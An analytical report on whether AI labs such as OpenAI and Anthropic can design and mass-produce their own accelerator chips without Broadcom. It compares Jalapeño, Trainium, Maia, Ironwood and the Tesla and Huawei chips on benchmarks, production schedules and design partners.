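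TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* accused OpenAI of some cherry-picking because it compared the systems per kilowatt rather than per chip. The choice makes a large difference. OpenAI divided each result by the chip's official power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by those ratings gives each chip's throughput.

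| Model | Jalapeño, tokens per second per chip | Nvidia, tokens per second per chip | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59,800 | 54,000 (GB200) | Jalapeño by 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13,700 | 16,500 (GB300) | Nvidia by 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12,700 | 16,600 (GB300) | Nvidia by 30% |

A per-chip comparison isn't obviously fairer, since a Blackwell chip contains two large processor dies and Jalapeño only one. The better measure depends on what the buyer is short of. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres, not of money or floor space. If so, it was right to design for work per watt. But a company short of packaging capacity would care more about how much work each chip can do.

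TechRadar also noticed that OpenAI published no GB300 result for GPT-OSS, the model on which Jalapeño had its biggest lead per kilowatt. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño delivered 104 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300 when both produced 169 tokens per second for each user. That ratio is easy to misread, because the GB300 was running at its top speed, where it is very inefficient, while Jalapeño could still go much faster.

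### The comparison with Rubin

Shan and colleagues measured output per megawatt of all the electricity the system needs, which is a stricter measure than OpenAI used. The chip's official power rating covers only a little over half of the power a Jalapeño system draws per chip. They found that Jalapeño still beat Blackwell at almost every speed.

Jalapeño did so without speculative decoding, which the other chips in the main comparison used. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This typically cuts the cost of each token to between a fifth and a third of what it would otherwise be, so Jalapeño would presumably do better once OpenAI added it.

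However, they considered Blackwell the wrong comparison. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. So does Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, which customers were already receiving. In published results, Rubin produced 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as the GB200. Jalapeño beat those results too, again without speculative decoding. The two were almost level on output per dollar, and part of Jalapeño's saving came from paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one.

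The Rubin figures came from Nvidia and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, and the Jalapeño figures came from OpenAI. Staff from SemiAnalysis watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that Jalapeño chips answered a set of maths questions about as accurately as Nvidia's, but they did not run the full set of benchmarks themselves. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI* also pointed out that no independent organization had produced the results.

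The workload was also easy, because in each test the user asks once and the model answers once. AI agents work through long exchanges with many steps, so the system has to store, retrieve and move earlier material. SemiAnalysis has a harder benchmark for agent work, AgentX, but Shan and colleagues had seen no Jalapeño results on it. Nvidia and AMD had already published AgentX results for newer and larger models than the three OpenAI chose. Jalapeño's lead may well shrink on such work, but the chip could lose a good part of that lead and still be competitive.

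### How much of the credit is OpenAI's?

First chips are usually poor. Lorica described a company's first attempt as more or less a free pass, and Shan and colleagues also regard Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, as an exception. If Tan means that AI companies cannot design competitive chips, Jalapeño is strong evidence against his claim, provided that OpenAI's share of the work explains the chip's quality.

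The published specifications suggest that much of it does. At its peak, the revised version of Jalapeño can do 13.4 quadrillion simple calculations per second on 700 watts, or about 19 trillion per watt. One Rubin processor die can do 17.5 quadrillion on 900 to 1,150 watts, or 15 to 19 trillion per watt. OpenAI tested the earlier version of Jalapeño, which is about a fifth less efficient than the revised one and so can do around 15 trillion per watt. On paper, then, the tested chip had no advantage over Rubin in calculations per watt.

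The chip's lead must come from something else, most likely from spending less time waiting for data. OpenAI gave each group of cores its own nearby section of memory and built a separate fast network for combining their results. An Nvidia GPU sends data through a more complicated memory system and makes up for the delays by working on a lot at once, which is harder when there are few users. These are architectural decisions, and OpenAI was responsible for both the architecture and the software. OpenAI says its team, with help from an AI coding tool, got the three open models running well within two months, although it had not planned to support them.

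Broadcom deserves some of the credit too. A careless physical design can waste power and slow down a good architecture. Jalapeño gets more memory bandwidth per watt than the other accelerators in SemiAnalysis's comparison, and both Broadcom and the memory maker may have contributed to that. But Broadcom also worked on Meta's chips, with less impressive results.

Tan's own position holds up better under the tests than the blunt version does. He said a chip able to compete with Nvidia's needs the best partner in silicon, and OpenAI had the partner he meant. To refute him, OpenAI would have to do as well with a weaker partner or with none. Jalapeño also meets only half of a lab's needs. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia for training, though OpenAI said in June that it was considering its own chips for training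 too.

OpenAI's first chip doesn't test the production reading, that AI companies cannot mass-produce chips without a design partner, because OpenAI hasn't tried to bring a chip to production alone. The speed of the design doesn't settle the matter either, since Tan's doubt was about what happens after a chip works in the lab, and in August Jalapeño had got no further than that.

### From samples to a gigawatt

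In the June announcement, Tan spoke of deploying "gigawatt scale data centers with Microsoft and other partners beginning in 2026". That could be true even if only a single rack were installed that year. OpenAI was more cautious, telling Axios that the real volume would come in 2027. By August it expected only a limited number of systems in 2026, according to Axios. OpenAI said it was still doing production qualification, which checks whether a chip is reliable enough to manufacture and use in quantity.

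Shan and colleagues expect most of the production at the end of 2027. They reported that OpenAI would be collecting reliability data with its data centre partners until January and that its next goal was 100 megawatts. By the conversion used earlier, that is roughly 64,000 to 80,000 chips. So even with Broadcom's help, OpenAI's next milestone was below the 100,000 chips that Tan had used as his test for companies working alone.

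This schedule is hard to reconcile with Tan's latest forecast for 2027 of 1.3 gigawatts, or about a million chips. If more than half of those arrive in the last three months of the year, the factory and its suppliers will have to finish 100,000 chips at least every 18 days. TSMC may well manage that, but a fault that required a respin would delay production by about six months and push most of the year's chips into 2028. If Tan meant Broadcom's fiscal year, which ends in October 2027, his forecast conflicts with this schedule even without a delay.

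In the latest news, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported in early December 2026 that OpenAI was discussing a data centre lease with SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which is also a major investor in OpenAI. The data centre would hold about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips. That is around 200,000 chips, or nearly a quarter of what Tan forecast for 2027.

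Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, places the site near Austin, Texas, and adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Citing The Information, Faisal also writes that the chips will not ship in large quantities until late 2027. This agrees with SemiAnalysis and makes it more likely that much of Tan's 1.3 gigawatts will slip into 2028. Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026), a short Chinese summary of the report, mentions that OpenAI is discussing other sites.

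The talks also show how expensive it is to finance a new chip. SB Energy wants to borrow billions of dollars for the data centre, and lenders have discussed interest rates in the high teens, according to Faisal. Broadcom had considered supporting the project's credit, but its current role is unclear. The high rates presumably reflect doubts about OpenAI's finances and the construction as well as the chip. Still, a lab bringing its first chip to production on its own would be unlikely to get better terms.

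### What is OpenAI doing with Samsung?

On 9 September 2026, Harrison Kim, the head of OpenAI Korea, told a press conference in Seoul that "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing" was one of the areas where OpenAI had made the most progress with Samsung. Kim did not elaborate, and Samsung said it could not confirm information about customers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026).

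Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* took the remark to mean that OpenAI would have chips made at Samsung's foundry as well as at TSMC. It added that OpenAI had not said whether this meant Jalapeño or a different processor. Kim may instead have been talking about memory. Shan and colleagues think Samsung probably supplies the HBM in Jalapeño, so "joint production" might not involve a second foundry.

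Even if Samsung manufactures OpenAI's processors, it would take work from TSMC, not from Broadcom. A second source of wafers could help with the shortages Tan described, but it would probably increase OpenAI's need for a design partner, since moving a design to another foundry takes months of rework.

Samsung could take on some of Broadcom's design work too, since it has reportedly worked on a custom chip for Meta, but Kim said nothing to suggest it will. Broadcom is already working on OpenAI's second and third chips, so if Samsung does replace Broadcom, it will probably be on a later chip.

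## Can Anthropic move from buying TPUs to designing its own chip?

When Hock Tan spoke in March 2026, Anthropic was already one of Broadcom's biggest XPU customers, but it was buying Google's TPUs, so its orders did not show whether it could design its own chip. Anthropic did not confirm until August that it was building a team to design one, and its first chip is unlikely to be in use before late 2028.

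### How Anthropic buys TPUs

An AI lab can rent TPUs from Google's cloud business or buy finished racks through Broadcom, and Anthropic does both. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimated that it would buy 400,000 of these from Broadcom for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google. On Broadcom's December call, Tan named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for Ironwood racks and disclosed a second order, worth $11 billion, for delivery in late 2026.

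In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to take about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027, on top of the 1 gigawatt it was receiving in 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Tan has since raised his forecasts for Anthropic to 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028.

Broadcom also lets Anthropic delay payment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract that took effect on 31 March 2026, less than four weeks after Tan's remarks. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a fee every quarter. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. If it left a note unpaid for five years, it would owe 56% more than the original fee.

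Outside investors finance some of the other racks, through the Apollo and Blackstone deal that Broadcom partly guarantees.

These arrangements tie Anthropic to both Google and Broadcom, but it could leave one without leaving the other. If Google offered Anthropic the 8t, the TPU that MediaTek works on, Broadcom could lose orders even if Anthropic never designed a chip. If Anthropic designed its own chip and hired Broadcom to bring it to production, Google would lose the business and Broadcom would keep it.

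### What Anthropic has confirmed

Much of what people say about Anthropic's chip comes from anonymous reports. The table separates these from the company's own statements.

| Date in 2026 | Development | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic is considering its own chips | Press report |
| Early July | It is talking to Samsung about manufacturing | Press report |
| Late July | It has approached SK Hynix about supply | Press report |
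| 5 August | It is building a team to design custom chips | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| 21 August | It has hired Amir Salek, who used to run Google's TPU business | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| Early November | A team of 15 is using Claude to help design a chip | Press report |

Reuters broke the story in April. *Anthropic Eyes Custom Chips Amid $30B Claude Surge*, a summary from the time, described the work as early-stage and put the cost of developing a custom chip at about $500 million.

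*Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) presents the plan as a response to a shortage of processors, but a new design doesn't create any new factory capacity. If TSMC made Anthropic's chip, it would need the same kinds of wafers and packaging as the TPUs Anthropic already has on order. A different foundry could add to the supply, which may explain the talks with Samsung reported in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) notes that Samsung has a much smaller share of the foundry market than TSMC, so Samsung may have more room for a new customer. But fewer companies have made large accelerators there, and Anthropic would have to choose early, since moving a finished design to another foundry takes months.

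The report about SK Hynix, which makes HBM, fits the same motive. If Anthropic bought its own memory, as Google reportedly does for the 8t, it wouldn't have to rely on a design partner's place in the queue for it. Neither set of talks is known to have led to a contract.

Anthropic's statement of 5 August was more limited. The company told Business Insider that it was building an in-house team to design custom chips together with future Claude models, so that Claude would run faster and more efficiently. *Anthropic确认组建自研AI芯片团队，采用“多芯片”策略支撑Claude扩张*, by 卜, reports that Anthropic also said it would keep using several kinds of chip, and that hardware from Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain important to its growth. In April, Anthropic had said that mixing chips meant it could "match workloads to the chips best suited for them". So even if its own chip succeeds, Anthropic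 plans to use it alongside the others.

### Who is Anthropic hiring?

In one of the job advertisements, Anthropic asked for people who had personally taken a chip through tape-out and into production, had realistic expectations about schedules, and could make important decisions without a large organization behind them. The salary was $320,000 to $485,000. Anthropic was evidently looking for production experience, which it can't license.

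Another advertisement was for verification engineers. SiliconANGLE reported that they would build simulated exercises in which Claude could learn to test chip designs. The emphasis was on formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a circuit behaves correctly in every possible case.

Salek is the most important known hire. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026), he helped found Google's chip programme, ran the TPU business until 2022 and delivered its first seven generations. If the seventh is Ironwood, he can have overseen only the early work on it, because Google announced it three years after he left. Few people know more about starting a chip programme at an AI company. But Google made all of those chips with Broadcom, so his work on them doesn't show that he could build a chip without a design partner.

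### What can 15 people do?

The figure of 15 comes from early November, when The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* described how the company was presenting its chip work before its share sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* added that the engineers expect Claude to shorten the design work, though they have only estimates. The 15 may not be everyone working on the chip, and Anthropic was still hiring. OpenAI's team wasn't large at first either. Reuters reported in February 2025 that it had 40 people, around when the nine months of design work on Jalapeño began. Broadcom did much of the rest of the work.

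Fifteen good engineers are enough to choose an architecture. They can study how Claude uses memory, decide how many cores the chip needs and simulate the alternatives. They could also write some of the logic, particularly the parts that differ from a TPU's.

A team this small would probably struggle first with verification, which takes roughly half of the time on a typical chip project. That would leave seven or eight people to check an entire accelerator. Claude may help a lot, but someone still has to decide what the chip should do in each situation and work out whether a failed test means a fault in the chip or in the test. Anthropic would probably also need contractors or a partner's engineers.

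Anthropic would almost certainly buy the SerDes and the memory interface, since a first-time team has little reason to design either from scratch. Physical design and packaging need specialists, and a lab with one chip in development would have trouble keeping them busy between tape-outs. A partner could do both, or Anthropic could hire a firm with a narrower role, such as Alchip, for the layout and rely on the foundry for much of the packaging.

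After tape-out, Anthropic's engineers would have to help find faults, because they would know best what the chip was meant to do. They could not also manage yield, testing, substrates and deliveries for hundreds of thousands of chips. Tan was asking about this stage in March, and none of the known hiring suggests that Anthropic intends to handle it alone. The advertisement mentions a small organization, which fits a team that designs the main parts and directs outside suppliers.

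So the team is evidence that Anthropic wants to design a chip, but not that it plans to move to customer-owned tooling (COT). That would require far more people, and Anthropic would need to start hiring them soon.

### What the filing to go public adds

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to list its shares on Nasdaq, gives good reasons for wanting its own chip. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its competitors as well as its suppliers, and that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". They may also learn about Anthropic's business from the capacity it orders.

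But the filing also shows how much Anthropic has promised to spend on other companies' chips. The total depends on what one counts. Forlini put it at $542 billion to $567 billion, based on the original filing. An amended version a week later listed $895.4 billion in compute commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic must pay part of this for capacity that cloud providers deliver, even if it doesn't use it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts these minimum payments at $276.2 billion, with $121.3 billion due to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Until it has used up those minimums, Anthropic saves nothing by moving work from a rented TPU to its own chip. Its chip therefore makes financial sense mainly for growth beyond what it has already ordered,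 or as a replacement for contracts it can end. For example, either side can cancel one of Anthropic's agreements to rent Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, with 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors).

Based on announced deals, 22V Research (2026) expects Anthropic's capacity to rise from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. If Anthropic had one gigawatt of its own chips by then, they would make up about 3% of the total.

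The filing also describes Anthropic Direct, a plan to lease computing equipment in data centres that partners build and run for Anthropic. Anthropic's payments under these leases come to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Forlini presents the plan as a way to depend less on competitors, but it would also give Anthropic somewhere to install its own chip. Google and Amazon rent out their own accelerators and might not be eager to host a rival chip.

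SiliconANGLE expects Anthropic to build an inference chip, like Jalapeño, because running models is often an AI company's largest computing expense. But Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most going to research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A chip used only to serve customers would not reduce most of that spending. An inference chip could probably help with more of it than this split suggests, because developing a model now also involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes huge numbers of answers, and the training process rewards the good ones.

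Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its application. Rijo's description of them includes a chip lease and financing agreements with Broadcom, Google and Amazon, but no contract with a foundry or a chip design partner. Companies have to file only their most important contracts, so Anthropic may have signed a smaller one. Still, the absence of such a contract suggests that in October the company had not yet committed to its own chip on a scale close to that of its TPU orders.

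### Will Broadcom get the work?

Anthropic has not publicly named a design partner. Broadcom is an obvious candidate, since it already supplies Anthropic's racks, helps finance them and took OpenAI's first chip to tape-out quickly. Anthropic's talks with Samsung don't rule Broadcom out, because Samsung could manufacture a chip that Broadcom had helped design. But Samsung might also offer to do some of the design work, and Anthropic may not want to depend even more on Broadcom, which it could owe $42 billion.

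Analysts have mostly estimated Broadcom's sales of TPUs to Anthropic, not its chances of winning work on the new chip. In April, the Japanese bank Mizuho expected those sales to reach $21 billion in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to crypto.news. The 2026 figure equals the combined value of the two orders Tan disclosed in 2025. After Anthropic's announcement, Liu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders* that the plan could change how orders are divided among the companies that help design custom chips, which could help or hurt Broadcom.

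Tan's forecast may be more informative. About a month after Anthropic confirmed its plans, he told investors to expect 10 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2028. He may think the new chip will come too late to matter that year, he may expect Broadcom to have a part in it, or he may be too optimistic. The schedule supports the first explanation.

### When could a first chip arrive?

Anthropic has announced no date for its own chip. OpenAI's schedule is the best basis for an estimate because OpenAI was also an AI lab making its first chip. It took 16 months to get from its first hires to tape-out. It planned the first deployment for about 13 months after tape-out, and most of the first year's large-scale output for about 25 months after tape-out. The table applies these intervals to Anthropic.

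| Assumptions | Tape-out | First deployment | Large volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began in April 2026, at OpenAI's pace | August 2027 | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| Work began in August 2026, at OpenAI's pace | December 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| Work began in August 2026, with 24 months to tape-out and one respin | August 2028 | March 2030 | March 2031 |

The first chips could therefore realistically be in use between late 2028 and early 2030, with large volumes between late 2029 and early 2031. The middle row seems the most likely if Anthropic hires a strong partner soon. The first row requires almost everything to go well, including a start in April, when Anthropic was reportedly still undecided. The last row isn't especially pessimistic, since most chips need a respin and 24 months to tape-out is still quick for a leading accelerator.

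All three rows assume a partner as capable as OpenAI's. If Anthropic chose COT instead and needed two chip generations to become reliable, it would get there between 2032 and 2034, based on the earlier estimate of six to eight years, or in about 2031 if it overlapped the two designs. Tan's "many years to come" looks about right for Anthropic if it refers to making chips without a partner.

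## Has any large company built AI chips without Broadcom?

Amazon has deployed more than a million of its own accelerators without using Broadcom as a design partner, which makes it the best American counterexample to Hock Tan's claim. But other design partners helped with its last two generations, and Microsoft seems to have used them too. Tesla and Huawei may have managed without any design partner, but Tesla's chip was much simpler than a modern accelerator, and Huawei had been designing chips for years before it made one for AI.

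### How Amazon makes Trainium

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip start-up, in 2015. The team now designs three families of chips for AWS, Amazon's cloud business: Nitro for networking and security, Graviton for general computing, and Trainium for AI (Schultz, *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*). Nitro and Graviton are easier to make than a large accelerator, and AWS needs a steady supply of both, so Annapurna has had a lot of practice making chips.

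Marvell was Amazon's design partner for Trainium2. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that development took far too long, and that Marvell had trouble designing the base layer that connects the processor to its memory and Alchip had to step in. Amazon then had the two firms compete for Trainium3 and chose Alchip.

For Trainium3, Annapurna designs the logic and licenses the SerDes from Synopsys, while Alchip does the physical design and the package. Amazon also made the SerDes problem easier by running each lane at 64 gigabits per second, less than a third of the speed of the 224G generation, and using 144 lanes to compensate. Patel and colleagues expect one version of Trainium4 to use 224G links and another to use Nvidia's NVLink, so that chip will be a better test of whether Amazon can keep up without Broadcom's SerDes.

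Amazon's Trainium3 comes in two versions. Alchip owns the masks for one, codenamed Anita, and buys the parts from TSMC. Annapurna owns the masks for the other, Mariana, and buys the parts itself. Most of the chips will be Mariana. Alchip does about the same amount of design work on each version, but Patel and colleagues expect it to earn less from Mariana.

Mariana comes close to customer-owned tooling (COT). Amazon owns the masks and deals directly with the foundry, as a COT customer would, but it still pays another company to lay out the chip. Trainium3 therefore doesn't refute Tan's claim if it means that AI companies cannot mass-produce chips without a design partner. It does show that a partner can do much less than Broadcom usually does. Amazon handles the ordering for most of its chips, and several firms sell the kind of work it leaves to Alchip. Alchip also leads the physical design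 of both versions of Trainium4, so Amazon probably won't move to full COT before the fifth generation.

### How many Trainium chips has Amazon made?

Amazon passed Tan's threshold of 100,000 chips long ago. daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, puts the total at 1.4 million chips over three generations. More than a million Trainium2 chips run Anthropic's Claude models. In October 2025, less than a year after Trainium2's general release, Amazon said that a single project for Anthropic already had nearly 500,000 of them.

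Marvell had helped to design those chips. Amazon hasn't published a figure for Trainium3, but its other statements allow a rough estimate. Chief executive Andy Jassy said in October 2026 that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*), which is about 2.25 million a year across all makes. AWS also plans to install 2 million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). If AWS keeps up its present pace, about a million of each year's accelerators will be Nvidia's and most of the rest will presumably be Trainium.

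*AWS Trainium 3 ramp set to boost Taiwan suppliers* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trainium3 servers were entering volume production in June 2026. Amazon has therefore very probably made more than 100,000 Trainium3 chips, and may have made that many of the version whose masks it owns.

Demand looks strong too. In April 2026, Amazon reported more than $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium. That isn't comparable with Broadcom's order figures, because AWS rents out the chips at a price that also has to cover buildings and electricity. By mid-2026, Amazon's chip business was bringing in more than $25 billion a year, but this includes Graviton and Nitro, and Amazon doesn't report Trainium separately.

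Trainium's biggest customers are the two AI labs that also have the largest known orders with Broadcom. Anthropic has committed to use up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium, and OpenAI has committed to 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Tan argued that developers of large language models need chips from "the best partner in silicon", but these two are willing to run their models on chips that Broadcom didn't help design. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so Anthropic's choice wasn't purely technical. But *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve customers and for reinforcement learning, which it would be unlikely to do if the chips were only experimental.

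### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft has had less success. It announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. In June 2025, The Information reported that the next one had slipped by at least six months, into 2026, because of late design changes, staff shortages and high turnover. Microsoft introduced it as Maia 200 in January 2026 and said it gave 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was then using. Microsoft hasn't said how many it has made, and in August Shan and colleagues still counted Maia among the programmes that had not made a successful start.

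Microsoft named TSMC as the manufacturer of Maia 200 but didn't name a design partner. Press reports have linked both GUC and Marvell to the programme. Most of the reported causes of the delay were Microsoft's own, so the delay is weak evidence about how good its partners were, and even weaker evidence about COT.

In December 2025, The Information also reported that Microsoft was discussing moving its custom chip work from Marvell to Broadcom. The move would be good evidence for Tan's claim, because Microsoft would be choosing Broadcom after trying the alternatives. Microsoft could also benefit from Broadcom's work without hiring it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's agreement with OpenAI gives it access to OpenAI's chip designs.

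### Are chips made without Broadcom half as fast?

Harlan Sur, the analyst who questioned Tan in March, said that COT efforts had at most half the performance of Broadcom's and were 12 to 18 months behind, but he didn't name any chips. A fair test is to compare Google's Ironwood, which Broadcom helped to develop, with Trainium3 and Maia 200, since all three became available within about three months of each other. The table uses the makers' published figures. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second, and the petaflop figures are for arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI.

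| Chip | Design partner | Petaflops (8-bit) | Memory bandwidth | Memory | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | Broadcom | 4.6 | 7.4 TB/s | 192 GB | About 1,100 W |
| Trainium3 | Alchip | 2.5 | 4.9 TB/s | 144 GB | Not published |
| Maia 200 | Not named | More than 5 | 7 TB/s | 216 GB | 750 W |

The power figures are measured differently. Microsoft's is a limit for the chip alone, while Ironwood's is the nearly 10 megawatts that Google quotes for a full cluster, divided by the cluster's 9,216 chips.

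On these numbers, Sur was almost right about Trainium3 and wrong about Maia 200. Ironwood does about 1.8 times as much arithmetic as Trainium3 and has 1.5 times the memory bandwidth, but Maia 200 does slightly more arithmetic than Ironwood. The release dates don't show a gap of 12 to 18 months either.

Published figures like these give the speed a chip could reach if it never had to wait for data, and they leave out its price. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Nvidia's GB300 has about six times the peak speed of Trainium3 with 4-bit numbers, but Trainium3 is at least as good value for running models.

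Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, replayed real coding sessions on the chips using SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark. Trainium3 did more work per dollar than every other accelerator in the comparison except Nvidia's Vera Rubin, whatever speed each user required. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gave the lead over the GB300 as 4% in its headline but reported that the advantage in performance per dollar reached 2.28 times, so the lead must vary a lot with the settings. Nvidia's system began each answer sooner.

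Chen and colleagues attribute the result to Amazon's very cheap supply chain and to the chip's design, which lets it use the full memory bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces. They found that Nvidia's GPUs couldn't do this. The cheap supply chain is awkward for Tan. Patel and colleagues write that Amazon leaves its design partners much less profit than Broadcom makes on its deals, so doing without Broadcom may be part of why Trainium3 is such good value.

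Ironwood also beat Nvidia's B200 on cost at its best setting, so a company can evidently make a competitive chip with Broadcom or with a cheaper partner.

Trainium3's biggest weakness is its software. Chen and Patel used the chips for a couple of weeks and liked them, but they ran into bugs and found the software far less mature than CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. This is a bigger problem for researchers, who keep changing their models, than for a team serving a finished one. Annapurna writes the software, so Broadcom probably couldn't have improved it much.

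The next generation of chips gives some support to Sur's estimate of the delay if Amazon is compared with Nvidia, but Sur was talking about Broadcom's lead. Amazon expects Trainium4 to have ten times the 4-bit speed of Trainium3, or about 25 petaflops, and to enter production in the second half of 2027. Nvidia's Rubin can do about 35 petaflops and began reaching customers in August 2026. OpenAI expects large volumes of Jalapeño, which Broadcom helped develop, only in late 2027, about when Trainium4 is due to enter production.

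Neither Trainium3 nor Maia 200 is a pure COT chip, so Sur's claim is hard to test in its strict form. If he meant chips that companies develop without Broadcom, his claim is too broad.

### Tesla and Huawei

Tesla's self-driving chip comes closer to COT. Pete Bannon, who led the design, described its history at an investor event in April 2019. Tesla began in February 2016, sent the design to Samsung's foundry in August 2017 and had working chips that December. It then made a corrected version and started putting the chips in new cars in March 2019, about three years after it began. Tesla delivered about 300,000 cars in the last nine months of 2019, each with two of the chips, so it probably passed Tan's threshold within months.

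Tesla licensed some standard blocks, such as processor cores from Arm, but has never named a design partner. Samsung may have helped with more than manufacturing. The chip was also far easier to make than a data centre accelerator. It was about a third the size of the largest dies, used an older manufacturing process and ordinary memory, and didn't need advanced packaging or fast links to thousands of other chips.

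Tesla had less success with a harder chip, the training accelerator it designed for its Dojo supercomputer. It disbanded the team in August 2025, according to Bloomberg. Elon Musk said it made no sense to divide Tesla's resources between two quite different AI chips. Tan made much the same argument about AI developers four months later. Musk has since said that Tesla will resume work on Dojo.

Huawei is the strongest counterexample if Chinese companies count. It develops its own AI models, runs a cloud business, and designs its Ascend accelerators through HiSilicon, a chip company it set up in 2004. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That limit is twice Tan's threshold, although Kessler meant it as a sign of weakness. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's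 yield had doubled in a year to nearly 40%, enough to make the production line profitable for the first time.

If Tan's claim is about production and is taken literally, Huawei probably refutes it. But Huawei is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Meta could do, because it had been designing chips for about 15 years before it launched its first large accelerator, and it sells its accelerators to other companies, as Nvidia does. It also had little choice. US sanctions kept it from hiring Broadcom, so it has put up with low yields and delays that Google would pay to avoid.

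| Chip | Volume | Known outside design help | How close to COT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | More than a million | Marvell, with help from Alchip | Not close |
| Trainium3 (Mariana) | Probably more than 100,000 | Layout and package from Alchip, SerDes from Synopsys | Fairly close |
| Maia 200 | Not published | Reports mention GUC and Marvell | Probably not close |
| Tesla's self-driving chip | About 600,000 in 2019 | Licensed blocks only | Probably COT, but a simpler chip |
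| Huawei's Ascend | Up to 200,000 in 2025 | None known | COT, by an experienced chip designer |

### Do most in-house chip programmes fail?

Sceptics of COT often argue that few such programmes succeed. Nobody seems to have counted them, and the failure rate could be higher than it looks because a company that gives up early may never announce that it tried. Dojo and Meta's Olympus were both abandoned recently. The Chinese phone maker Oppo also closed its chip company, Zeku, in May 2023, after four years, when it had about 3,000 employees. Oppo blamed the economy and weak phone sales rather than any technical failure.

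Apple is the best example of success, and it succeeded partly at Broadcom's expense. It bought a small chip company, P.A. Semi, in 2008 and released the A4, its first own-brand phone and tablet processor, in 2010. Samsung played a large part in the early chips. Apple gradually took over more of the design, introduced its own processor core in 2012 and began moving production to TSMC in 2014. It now ships its own processors in more than 200 million phones a year.

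Broadcom long supplied the chip that handles Wi-Fi and Bluetooth in iPhones. In January 2023, Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to replace it with its own design in 2025, and Apple did so that September with the N1 chip in the iPhone 17. This is the closest precedent for customers replacing Broadcom's chips with their own, which Tan says won't happen to his AI business for many years. Apple needed a lot of time even though the N1 is much smaller than an AI chip. Its cellular modem took even longer. Apple bought Intel's modem business, with about 2,200 employees, in 2019 and didn't ship its first modem until 2025. Apple is still a Broadcom customer for other radio parts.

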